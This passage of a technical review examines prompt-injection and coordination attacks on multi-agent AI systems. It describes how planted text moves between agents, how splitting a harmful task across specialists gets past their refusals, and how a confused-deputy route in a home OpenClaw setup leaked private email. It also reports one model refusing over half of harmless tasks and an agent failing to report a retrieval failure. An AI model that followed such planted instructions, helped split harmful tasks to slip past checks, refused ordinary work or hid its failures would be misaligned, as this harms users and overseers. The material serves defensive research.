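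Scoped tools left attacks between agents at 31%. They stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but a compromised agent could still pass false information or a false approval to the next one. They moderately reduced the other categories, cutting attacks on coordination from 28% to 16% and attacks in tool results from 43% to 34%. This is one of the few tests of scoped tools on their own, and it supports using them to limit damage but not relying on them to stop attacks from spreading.

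Paul and Nandy state that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the four rates in the bottom row average about 3.2%, with or without weighting by category size. The discrepancy reflects either an error or an unexplained calculation. Some of the separate rates are also hard to reconcile with 50 attempts per attack, since 2.8% of the 200 attempts between agents would be 5.6 successes. The broad differences between defences are therefore more informative than the exact numbers.

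#### Manipulating a router through its list of agents

An attacker can also influence routing without sending a request if the router relies on descriptions written by outsiders. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) explains that the router has to read these descriptions, so hostile text in them can reach a privileged part of the system. *Beyond Plain MCP* found the same weakness in routers that chose tools.

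In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) studied agent cards, the descriptions that agents publish under Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol lets publishers sign their cards, but a correctly signed card can still misstate what the agent does. They wrote manipulated cards covering ten kinds of attack and asked nine models to identify them. The best model caught 92.3% and the worst 25.8%. When they altered real cards instead, the best model caught 97.0% and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. A company that needs outside agents could use such a check to decide which cards a person should review.

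### What a signature proves

Signing messages had by far the largest effect on attacks between agents in Paul and Nandy's experiment, but it wouldn't have stopped OMNI-LEAK. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. In OMNI-LEAK, the compromised database specialist would have signed its reply, and the orchestrator would have accepted the signature as genuine. *MESA* (2026) notes more generally that authentication between agents doesn't show whether the sender has been compromised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers don't need access to the channels between agents, because a compromised agent relays the attack through its normal messages.

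Paul and Nandy say the figure fell from 31% to 2.8% because an attacker can't forge a valid signature for injected instructions. That explains why signing would stop text that imitates a message from another agent, but not why it would stop hostile text in a compromised agent's own reply. The result may therefore depend on how the test delivered its attacks.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Signed but Not Safe*. In their system, an orchestrator reads a request, such as one to grant someone access to a computer system, and writes a list of the user's requirements. Each item contains an exact quotation from the request and a rule that software can check. Software signs the list and sends it to two specialists and an agent that combines their proposals. The software checks the final decision against the list before carrying it out.

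Signing worked well against changes made in transit. When an attacker altered an unsigned list, the system running the small open model Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that violated the user's requirements in 79.2% of tasks. With signed lists it never did, but in nearly every case this was because it refused to act, so an attacker could still stop the work.

An attacker who got a line of text in front of the orchestrator before it wrote the list did much better. The share of tasks ending in a harmful decision rose as follows, even though the system used signed lists:

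| Model | No attack | Attack before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Under the attack, every harmful decision followed from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Similarly, a signature on a receptionist's brief would assure the specialist that the brief came from the receptionist, but not that it matched what the user wanted. The three models were small, and larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes when writing the list.

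Chen and colleagues also designed a filter to catch bad lists before signing. It blocked all the harmful decisions in this test, but it refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. They call this a best case because they based the filter's word lists on the same attack templates used in the test.

*PCM* (2026) proposes a stronger signature, designed for cases where the attacker fully controls the sending agent. A separate service holds the keys and keeps a permanent log of the agent's actions, so the agent can't sign just anything. This would help a receiver detect false claims about what an agent had done, but it would help less against OMNI-LEAK, where the database specialist really had retrieved the data it sent.

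### Checks between agents

Other defences examine what the agents tell each other. Chen and colleagues compared a software check of the final decision with a check by another model given the same information. Of 61 decisions that violated the user's requirements, the software caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. The software also raised fewer false alarms. The comparison used Qwen3-8B. The software check is possible only when someone has written the requirement as a precise rule.

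*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of check. Software enforces which agents may contact each other, which tools they may use and what format their messages must have. A separate model checks for injected instructions and for messages that don't fit the sender's or receiver's role. The system can then allow the action, block it, ask the agent to reconsider or ask the user to confirm. In a case like OMNI-LEAK, a rule could stop the mail specialist from accepting a recipient the user had not authorised.

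They tested this on GPT-5.6-Terra, Grok-4.3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B, using six benchmarks that included OMNI-LEAK. Attacks succeeded 71.5% to 86.3% less often, depending on the model, and the checks caused no substantial loss of useful work. These figures combine results from OMNI-LEAK with results from very different attacks, including some that only slow a model down, so they don't show how many leaks of this kind the checks would stop.

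Hagag and colleagues found that checking each action cut a compromised GPT-5.4 agent's success rate by 60 percentage points in a coding test but gave no measurable protection against agents that worked together.

### Newer models

In the closest comparison between older and newer models, a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did worst and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. With no added defence, planted instructions succeeded 24.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5. But they also succeeded only 2.1% of the time against the small, older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, perhaps because it was too weak to carry out many of the attacks. It completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. Claude Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect caution, since it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack.

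These attacks were fixed, and searches found no repeat of the original OMNI-LEAK experiment that tested the strongest models of late 2026 without added defences. The success rates above are therefore out-of-date estimates for those models, but the attack's route doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Why securing each agent separately isn't enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues reran the OMNI-LEAK system using GPT-5.2, with a defence called CaMeL running inside every agent. None of five attacks succeeded. Five runs would be weak evidence by themselves, but CaMeL blocks this attack by design. The hostile record can't make the database specialist open the private table, because the specialist makes its plan before reading the record.

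A slightly different attack still got through. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague called Julie on Slack, and the attacker had planted instructions in the applicant database. Every agent again used GPT-5.2 and CaMeL:

1. The database specialist retrieved the records as planned, and the hostile text had no effect on it.
2. The orchestrator stored the result as a variable and had a quarantined model summarise it, also as planned.
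3. The orchestrator then inserted the summary, including the hostile text, into its instructions to the notification specialist.
4. The notification specialist treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user. It made a new plan that sent the details to Julie and also to the attacker.

Each agent followed its own plan correctly. The failure happened because untrusted data became trusted instructions when it moved from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their larger experiment worked this way.

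They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose one agent in a system reads untrusted data. If it can call a second agent, some user request will lead it to include that data in the second agent's instructions. If the second agent calls the first instead, the first returns the data in its answer, and the second can include it in the instructions for its next call. The proof assumes that agents can put any result they receive into any later instruction.

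Their solution removes that possibility by splitting each message in two. One part contains instructions, and software keeps all tool results out of it. The other carries data as variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This separation stopped every attack in their larger experiment.

A clinic's receptionist could use the same separation in its briefs by using a fixed instruction for each kind of task and passing the patient's message as data.

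## Experiments on what specialists miss when they see only part of a task

Most of the defences tested so far give each agent less to read or fewer tools to use. But a specialist that receives less also has less information about what its work is for. This can cause failures even without planted hostile text, when the user asks for something harmful or an agent makes a mistake.

### Harmful requests split into harmless steps

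Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can only refuse what it recognises as harmful. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from ORBIT, tested whether dividing a task among agents makes harm harder to recognise. The study adapted three single-agent test sets: 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. Each set also had 42 or 50 ordinary tasks. The study compared 13 arrangements of agents, using six models in the browser tests and fewer in the others.

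In the arrangements with specialists, an orchestrator receives the request and calls specialists that can each perform only certain actions. The browser version with four specialists has one each for clicking, filling in forms, scrolling and opening pages. In simpler arrangements, the orchestrator delegates to a single executor that has all the tools. GPT-4o gave these results in the browser tests:

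| Arrangement | Harmful tasks refused at the planning stage | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 10% | 92.9% |
| One executor, given a general plan | 94% | 5% | 83.3% |
| One executor, given a detailed plan | 90% | 5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, given one action at a time | 82% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Three specialists | 43% | 27% | 97.6% |
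| Four specialists | 45% | 31% | 97.6% |

With 100 tasks, the rise from 10% to 38% is too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 10% to 5% could be. The slight improvement on ordinary tasks amounts to one or two more tasks out of 42. Still, a developer who tested only ordinary performance would have seen no sign that the system had become more likely to do harm.

One of the harmful tasks was to write an email impersonating a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refused, but the orchestrator had one specialist fill in the address, subject and message, and another click send. Each specialist started with only the orchestrator's instruction in its context. The specialist that filled in the message could read it, but an email asking for project details looks ordinary to an agent that doesn't know the sender is an impostor.

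This explains why the specialists didn't refuse, but not why the orchestrator, which had the whole request, refused much less often than the single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that no agent was responsible for judging the whole task, since the orchestrator divided it up without assessing its safety and the specialists couldn't see enough to do so. The orchestrator was told to choose a specialist and give it a specific instruction, and none of the agents' instructions mentioned safety. Splitting the task into small steps doesn't seem to be the cause by itself, because an orchestrator that gave a single executor one action at a time completed only 3% of the harmful tasks. Having several specialists to choose from seems to have made the difference, but the experiment doesn't show why.

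### Different results with other models and tasks

The effect depended heavily on the model. This table shows the share of harmful browser tasks each model completed:

| Model | One agent | One executor, general plan | Two specialists | Three specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
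| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21% | 40% | 34% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 35% |

Models with stronger safety training seem to recognise harm from less information. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. But completion rates understate the harm. When a GPT-5.4 orchestrator gave a single executor a detailed plan, the system took at least one harmful action in 28% of tasks, compared with 3% for a single agent.

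In the coding tests, even delegating to one executor made GPT-4o more likely to complete harmful tasks. The rate rose from 9.4% for a single agent to between 14.4% and 25.0% with one executor, depending on how the orchestrator delegated. It was 25.6% with two specialists and 17.5% with four. The coding specialists refused far more often than the browser specialists, probably because the purpose of malicious code is easier to recognize than that of a click. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks, however the work was divided.

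The desktop results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o completed at most 9.1% of the harmful tasks with specialists, but it also completed almost none of the ordinary tasks, so the low rate may only reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks as a single agent, 15.9% with one executor and 6.8% with four specialists. The last two results each differ from the single agent's by only two tasks.

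The safest way to connect the agents depended on the type of task. In the browser tests with GPT-4o, an orchestrator with four specialists completed 31% of the harmful tasks, compared with 16% when the specialists worked in a fixed order without an orchestrator and 7% when they delegated freely to one another. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the freely delegating agents refused more because they could see the overall goal. In the coding tests, however, the fixed order completed the most harmful tasks, at 42.5%, and the orchestrator completed the fewest, at 17.5%.

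In all these tests, the attacker was the user. Hagag and colleagues did not test indirect injection, so their results don't show whether dividing a task among specialists makes planted instructions more or less dangerous.

The results also apply more directly to orchestrators than to receptionists. When a receptionist forwards a whole request to one specialist, that specialist can still judge it. The risk returns when a request needs several specialists. Suppose a member of the clinic's staff asks the assistant to find a neighbour's test result and email it to the neighbour's employer. The records specialist would receive a routine request for a result, and the mail specialist would receive a routine request to send a message. Replacing the request with a fixed form protects specialists from hostile wording, but it would also remove any mention of the request's purpose.

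### How often missing information causes mistakes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) studied honest mistakes in seven multi-agent systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems and did general tasks. The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. Six experts examined 150 records of the agents' work, which led to a list of 14 kinds of failure. A model then used the list to label 1,642 records.

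The most common failures were repeating steps (15.7%), taking actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), not recognising that a task was finished (12.4%) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%). The 14 percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all failures, not of all runs.

Four of the 14 failure types involve information that an agent lacked or didn't use: guessing instead of asking for clarification (6.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%). Together they make up about one failure in eight. In one case, an agent with access to a phone service didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, and the supervisor didn't ask. The supervisor kept trying to log in with a username in the wrong format until the task failed.

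Many of the other failures could happen to a single agent too, and Cemri and colleagues did not compare each system with a single agent doing the same work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The list is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how much of it is due to dividing the work.

### What gets lost in a brief

There is a mathematical reason to expect some loss. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that has the full context, *C*, with one that receives only a message, *M*, written from it. If *Y* is the correct answer, then:

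*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An ideal agent with the full context would therefore do at least as well as one with only the message. Real models can do worse with a long context because irrelevant material distracts them. A specialist also has data that the receptionist lacks, so the inequality applies only to information the receptionist had but left out of the message.

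*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured this kind of omission in a test where an orchestrator gathered requirements and delegated the programming to a sub-agent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew a detail that the program needed but never passed it on. On compliance-review tasks, where most of these cases occurred, the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate may be higher because the count excludes details that the orchestrator passed on only after the sub-agent had written the code.

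A brief can also mention a fact without conveying its significance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents simulated office tasks, each with an unmet condition, such as a security review required before a document could leave the company. A reviewing agent correctly identified the condition every time. Another agent then wrote a brief for an executor, which couldn't see the original policy.

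The executor never took a forbidden action when the brief stated the condition in full, but did so 60.8% of the time when the brief left the condition for somebody else to deal with. Several rounds of summarising weakened or removed the condition in 97.2% of briefs and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of cases. At the clinic, a rule that a patient must sign a consent form before her file leaves the building might reach the mail specialist as a note that the form is still being processed.

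Sun and colleagues then took 64 of the briefs and gave each to two executors. The executors took forbidden actions in 85.2% of these runs. Adding four facts reduced this to zero: that the action must stop, what condition was unmet, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The starting rate was high partly because the executors were told to trust the brief and not to stop for mere warnings. But specialists in a receptionist design often have to trust the brief too, because it may be the only information they have.

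Besides lengthening briefs, a designer can change what they are written from. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss between successive agents came from writing each note from the previous one. Early notes leave out observations that don't yet seem important, and later agents can't recover them. Writing every note from the full record, still within the 300-character limit, recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models in the settings where the loss was greatest. A receptionist could likewise write each brief from Ana's original messages instead of an earlier summary.

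Information can also be lost when an agent reports back to the orchestrator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that asked another agent to find figures on a particular website. The agent couldn't retrieve them but didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Telling agents to report such failures helped only a little.

A specialist may also fail to ask for what it needs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private records and could message the others. The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The lead agent often contacted nobody unless the task said which agent held the missing documents. In one antitrust case, it reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent on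 its contact list had it. No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The paper does not report how common these failures were, and many of its agents represented different organisations. Even so, the clinic should tell its receptionist which records each specialist holds, rather than assume that the agents will find out.

### Requests sent to the wrong specialist

A router's accuracy depends partly on what it reads. In a small test of 26 cases, *OrchestraBench* (2026) compared routers that read only a task's labels with routers that read its description. When the labels were misleading, the label-based router was wrong every time. The description was enough for both a model and a simple program, which compared its words with examples for each route, to be right every time. The clinic could make the same mistake as the label-based router if it routed attachments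 by file name to keep their contents away from the receptionist.

Accuracy also falls as the number of specialists grows. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), the share of queries that a router handled entirely correctly fell from 39% to 17% as the list of available agents grew. With the longest list, 19% of the router's choices sent a specific query to a general-purpose agent. Giving it a shortlist cut that share to 4% and raised the share of queries it got at least partly right from 69% to 80%.

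These rates are much worse than those for AgentGate, which chose the wrong agent about one time in eight, but a clinic with four clearly different specialists has an easier problem than a company with a large catalogue. A general-purpose specialist would also be a security mistake, because it would probably have the widest scope, and the most common routing error would then send requests to the agent that could do the most damage.

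### Errors and cost under central coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system on six sets of tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the systems had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. Its success rate varied widely:

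| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The orchestrator helped most when agents could work on separate parts of a question at the same time, such as a company's filings and news about it. It did the most harm in Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. There, the orchestrator assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. More generally, extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The results for bug fixing and command-line work are less certain, because each combination of model and system attempted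 only 20 tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the orchestrator succeeded 46.3% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, but the orchestrator's system took 27.7 turns per task, while the single agent took 7.2. The extra turns come from repeated exchanges between the orchestrator and its sub-agents, so a receptionist that routes a request once and lets the specialist reply should avoid most of them.

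Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 under an orchestrator and 17.2 when agents worked independently. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The orchestrator failed 53.7% of tasks, hardly more than the single agent's 53.4%.

Central coordination reduced one kind of lost context: single agents failed to use an earlier fact that they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the system with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator combining and cross-checking the results, which a receptionist that never sees the specialists' answers can't do. However, the sub-agents all had the same tools, so the study doesn't measure how much performance suffers when each specialist gets only the data for its own job.

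### Who should judge the whole request

Software can prevent some of these failures by checking a rule at the point of action, without anyone having to judge the whole request. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, having the executor look up a permission reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, even though the briefs were still misleading. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the agent's own limit, but together they exceed the company's cap. A payment system that kept a running total could refuse the last credit even if no agent knew what the others had given.

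A rule like this doesn't help when a request is harmful because of its purpose. The staff member who wants a neighbour's test result may be entitled to open the file and to send email. Somebody has to consider both actions together with the reason for them.

The receptionist is an obvious candidate for judging requests because it already receives the whole request. But in the browser tests, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful tasks at the planning stage when it had one executor to delegate to, and only 40% when it had two specialists to choose from. A clinic therefore can't assume that a receptionist will judge requests well just because it can see them. The clinic could instruct the receptionist to decide whether a request is acceptable before considering where to send it, or give that decision to a separate checker. Hagag and colleagues did not test either option.

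A separate checker needs the original request, since the brief may omit the request's purpose or one of its conditions. It also needs the user's earlier requests, because a harmful goal can be spread over a series of requests that may look harmless one at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes such series, typically seven requests long. A receptionist that treats every message as new would miss the pattern even if it judged each message carefully.

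The checker should then see what the specialists are about to do, because a harmless request can still lead to a harmful action. A list of actions may not be enough. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that secretly copied image files. A monitor given only the low-level actions classified them as harmless because they could have been part of an ordinary backup, but a monitor also given the agent's reasoning detected the harm.

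Giving every specialist more information does not adequately replace a checker. When Hagag and colleagues let the four browser specialists and their orchestrator see one another's actions and reasoning, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 31% to 33% with GPT-4o and from 35% to 45% with Llama 70B. With GPT-5.4 it fell from 3% to 1%, a drop that could be due to chance. At the clinic, sharing everything would also undo the separation between the specialists' data.

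A checker also has to test the right thing. Cemri and colleagues found that many existing checkers checked work only superficially, even when instructed to be thorough. In one software-writing system, the checker approved a chess program because the code compiled, even though the program did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved that system's success rate by 15.6%. This shows that such a check can catch honest mistakes, but not that it would catch a user hiding a harmful purpose.

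The checker's broad view conflicts with the aim of limiting what each agent can see, and hostile text in a request or record could compromise the checker. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving it no tools and letting it answer only "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person". A compromised checker could still approve a harmful request or block a legitimate one, but it couldn't open a file or send an email itself. Software can also replace private data with a description, such as "one patient's test result, addressed to someone outside the clinic", which is enough to raise a question about the neighbour's employer without revealing the result.

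## Assistants that use the design, as their makers and operators describe them

The open-source assistant OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, combines fixed routing rules with software limits on what each agent can reach. Omar Shahine runs ten agents at home on OpenClaw, and Brooks McMillin runs 19 at home on software he wrote himself. Both have published accounts describing failures that the experiments, which used simpler systems, were unlikely to reveal.

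### How OpenClaw routes messages

People write to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage. A program called the Gateway receives the messages and acts as the receptionist. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing*, the Gateway's rules, called bindings, can match a particular sender, group, account or whole channel, and the most specific matching rule applies. A clinic could send messages from its doctors' phone numbers to one agent and all other WhatsApp messages to another.

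A message that matches no binding goes to the default agent. In a new installation, this is the personal assistant of the operator (whoever runs the system), and it may have access to everything. If the operator forgets to add a binding, a stranger's message can therefore reach the most powerful agent.

Bindings depend on who is writing and where, but not on what they want. A clinic could use them to keep patients away from an agent meant for staff. But to separate billing from medical records, it would have to give each service its own phone number or let the first agent pass requests on to specialists.

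### What limits an OpenClaw agent

Each agent has its own folder, credentials and conversation history, but these are weaker barriers than they seem. An agent starts in its own folder but can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment. If an agent's login to an online service expires, OpenClaw may instead use the default agent's login for the same account profile. To give a specialist a separate account, the operator has to sign in from that specialist.

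Tool lists are a firmer limit. ClawCentral's *Multi-Agent Sandbox & Tools Configuration*, a hosting service's copy of an OpenClaw guide, lists eight stages at which the software can remove tools from an agent, some for the whole system and others for a single agent. A later stage can remove more tools but can't restore any that an earlier stage removed, so permissions only shrink, as they do in Muruaga's calculation. In one example, the owner's agent keeps all its tools while an agent for the family's group chat can only read files.

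The family agent in that example also runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that the standard sandbox has no network access and that programs inside it can't change its system files. An attacker who got a command to run there couldn't use it to send anything over the internet. But sandboxing is off by default, and when it's off, commands run directly on the operator's computer without needing approval.

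### One trusted operator

The defaults are permissive because OpenClaw's developers intend each Gateway for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. People who might attack each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate computers or under separate user accounts. The developers accept a report of prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack gets past a policy, login or sandbox.

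By that standard, a clinic shouldn't put patients and staff on one Gateway, however carefully it wrote its bindings. A separate Gateway for patients wouldn't be enough if they all used the same agent, since they have no reason to trust each other.

The developers share the aim of the receptionist design. They advise operators to decide first who can talk to the assistant and then where it can act. Last, they advise operators to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could do.

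How well the software does this depends on settings that can change. In July 2026, agents couldn't message each other unless the operator turned messaging on. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 warn that, if an operator has left the relevant settings blank, agents with the right tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those with other users. At a clinic, such an upgrade could let the appointments specialist read what the records specialist had told Ana about her test result, even though nobody had changed the appointments specialist's tool list.

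OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains how to restrict this access. The operator can list the agents that may contact each other, and both the sender and the recipient must then be on the list. But an empty list imposes no restriction. The software removes deleted agents from the list, so deleting the last agent on it lets every agent contact every other. Sandboxing an agent limits which conversations it can open, but agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's conversations.

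OpenClaw's documentation describes these controls without reporting how often attacks succeed against them. Cheng and Tsao's two-agent experiment ran on OpenClaw but didn't test bindings or sandboxes.

### Ten agents in one home

Shahine's *Multi-Agent Architecture* describes a system that began with three agents, one each for him, his family and group chats. He has since added seven more and groups the ten into five tiers: agents that talk to people, agents that process automatic events, a mail agent, a dinner planner and an agent that works on a second computer.

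| Agent | Whose text it reads | What it can use | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | The owner, verified email senders, web pages | All files, a browser, approved commands | Serves the owner |
| Family; group chats (two agents) | Family members, people in the chats, web pages | Web search, messages, some calendars, a few approved commands | Restricts other people's access |
| WhatsApp | People writing on WhatsApp, web pages | Similar tools, plus read-only travel data | Keeps faults within one channel |
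| One busy group chat | People in that chat | The same as the group agent | Keeps its conversation and customs separate |
| Home sensors | Events from smart-home devices | Ten read-only home tools | Filters out routine events |
| Travel | Changes to bookings and flights | Travel tools | Filters out routine events |
| Mail | Email in the owner's private account | Mail tools, with the owner's approval | Contains prompt injection |
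| Dinner planner | Web pages, calendars | Calendar, contacts, browser | Keeps its own records and schedule |
| Second computer | Tasks from the main agent | Files, commands and a browser there | The work has to happen on that machine |

The mail agent is the only one Shahine added mainly because of prompt injection. Most of the others keep irrelevant material out of the main agent's context or do a job that needs its own records. Some of these are still well isolated. For example, the home-sensor agent can check whether a door is locked but can't unlock it, so a hostile event couldn't make it unlock the door directly.

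The iMessage routing avoids the problem of a powerful default agent. One binding sends messages from the owner's number to the main agent, and others send messages from family members' numbers to the family agent. All other iMessage traffic goes to the restricted group agent. If Shahine forgets to add a binding for someone, they get too little access rather than too much.

Only the mail agent can open the owner's private Fastmail account. It can't run commands, browse the web or message people directly, and the owner must approve each use of a mail tool. Messages to a separate Apple Mail account go straight to the main agent once software has verified the sender, though a verified sender can still forward hostile text. Shahine used to have another agent sort these messages first, but removed it because the mail channel already did the same checks.

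#### How the restricted agents reach the main agent

Family, group and WhatsApp agents can send requests to the main agent when they need a tool they don't have. The event agents use the same channel to report anything important, and the mail agent uses it to return summaries. All these messages are free text. The main agent is an orchestrator because it can then call other agents. As a result, the exposure of almost every agent that can message it includes nearly the whole system.

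This connection caused the system's only reported security failure, which Shahine describes in *Agent-to-Agent Communications*. A restricted agent requested private email from the main agent. The main agent, acting as a confused deputy, ran the command that fetched the email and returned the contents to the restricted agent's conversation. Researchers have found a similar route through ServiceNow's agent teams.

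Shahine turned off messaging between agents, then restored it with new protections. Restricted agents can now run only commands on an approved list, can't use the private mail tools, and can't start a copy of the main agent. He writes that the command lists and the tool restrictions each block the original route on their own. But in the incident, the restricted agent got the main agent to run the mail command, and limits on the restricted agent's own tools wouldn't have prevented that.

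Two other changes do address the route. The main agent no longer has the private mail tools, so it has to ask the mail agent, and the owner must approve what the mail agent does. An attacker would have to get past the owner as well as the models. However, the owner relies on the agents for an accurate explanation of what they are doing. Before first opening the mailbox, the mail agent sends a line stating who asked and what it will search for, but that line may be wrong if an attacker has already misled the main agent.

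Other private information has less protection. The main agent can read any file on the computer and reply to a restricted agent without approval. Its instructions forbid it to share financial data this way, but no software rule prevents it. The software labels each message with its sender, and agents can't forge the label. As with signed messages, the label identifies the sender but doesn't show whether somebody has compromised that agent, and the model still has to decide what to do with the information.

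Shahine rates the remaining risk as low, partly because a family member could text him for the same information. This reasoning is reasonable for requests that really come from his family. It doesn't cover hostile text on a web page that the family agent opens, because the stranger who wrote the page couldn't expect Shahine to share the information if asked.

#### Eight tests of the protections

Shahine ran eight tests in March 2026, and the system passed all of them. One checked that agents could exchange an ordinary message, and another checked the sender label. The other six were attacks:

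- Three asked a restricted agent to get private email through the main agent. The restricted agent refused each time, so the main agent never received the request.
- One asked the family agent to start a copy of the main agent. It didn't have the tool it needed, and it also replied that it would refuse.
- Two gave the mail agent hostile emails, one obvious and one written as if by a relative. It made no tool calls in response to either.

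These results are mostly evidence of how the models behave. Only the attempt to start a copy hit an enforced limit. The tests also left out the most important case, in which an attacker has already compromised the restricted agent and it passes the request on to the main agent. In the original incident, the main agent complied with such a request, and none of the tests shows that it would now refuse.

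Shahine wrote the attacks himself and reports one result for each. Six refusals in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate of almost 40%, even if the attacks were a fair sample of what an attacker would try. He recommends repeating the tests after OpenClaw upgrades, but all his published results are from March, and in September he changed how the agents connect to outside tools.

#### Differences between the description and the settings

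Shahine writes that only the main agent can list other agents' conversations or read their history. He considers this the main protection against other agents finding and contacting the mail agent. But the sample settings on the same page give both abilities to the family, group, WhatsApp and travel agents. Other settings allow agents to see all conversations, and allow these four and the mail agent to contact each other. If the real system uses these settings, an agent in a group chat could read the mail agent's summaries of private email.

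Files may offer another route, because the group agent has a tool for reading them and its sample settings neither put it in a sandbox nor confine it to its own folder. OpenClaw warns that its software stores conversations as files that any program with access to the disk can read. A setting elsewhere could block this access. The samples may also be out of date, since they leave the dinner planner off the list of agents that may exchange messages, although Shahine says it messages the mail agent.

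A written description therefore isn't enough to work out an agent's exposure. An operator has to check the settings in use and then try the forbidden actions. For example, Shahine could tell the group agent to open the mail agent's history and check whether the software blocked it. This would test the limit without depending on whether the model detected an attack.

### Nineteen agents and a shared memory

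McMillin is a security engineer at Dropbox, but he built his agents as a personal project. His conference talk *Building Secure Agentic Systems* (McMillin, 2026) describes 19 agents and 73 tools. The agents include a task manager for programming work, a security researcher and a business analyst, and he can start them from a command line, a web page, a voice app or Slack. Accounts of the talk mention no receptionist, so his system is mainly evidence about limits on specialist agents.

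Each agent has a list of the tools it may use, with read, write or admin permission for each. Tools are locked unless McMillin grants them. According to *Building Secure Agentic Systems*, a summary someone else wrote from the talk's transcript, every agent gets its own copy of a tool server, which checks each call. If an agent with read access to the memory tries to write to it, the server blocks the call and returns an error message that the model can interpret. The server can also restrict file tools to certain folders and file types.

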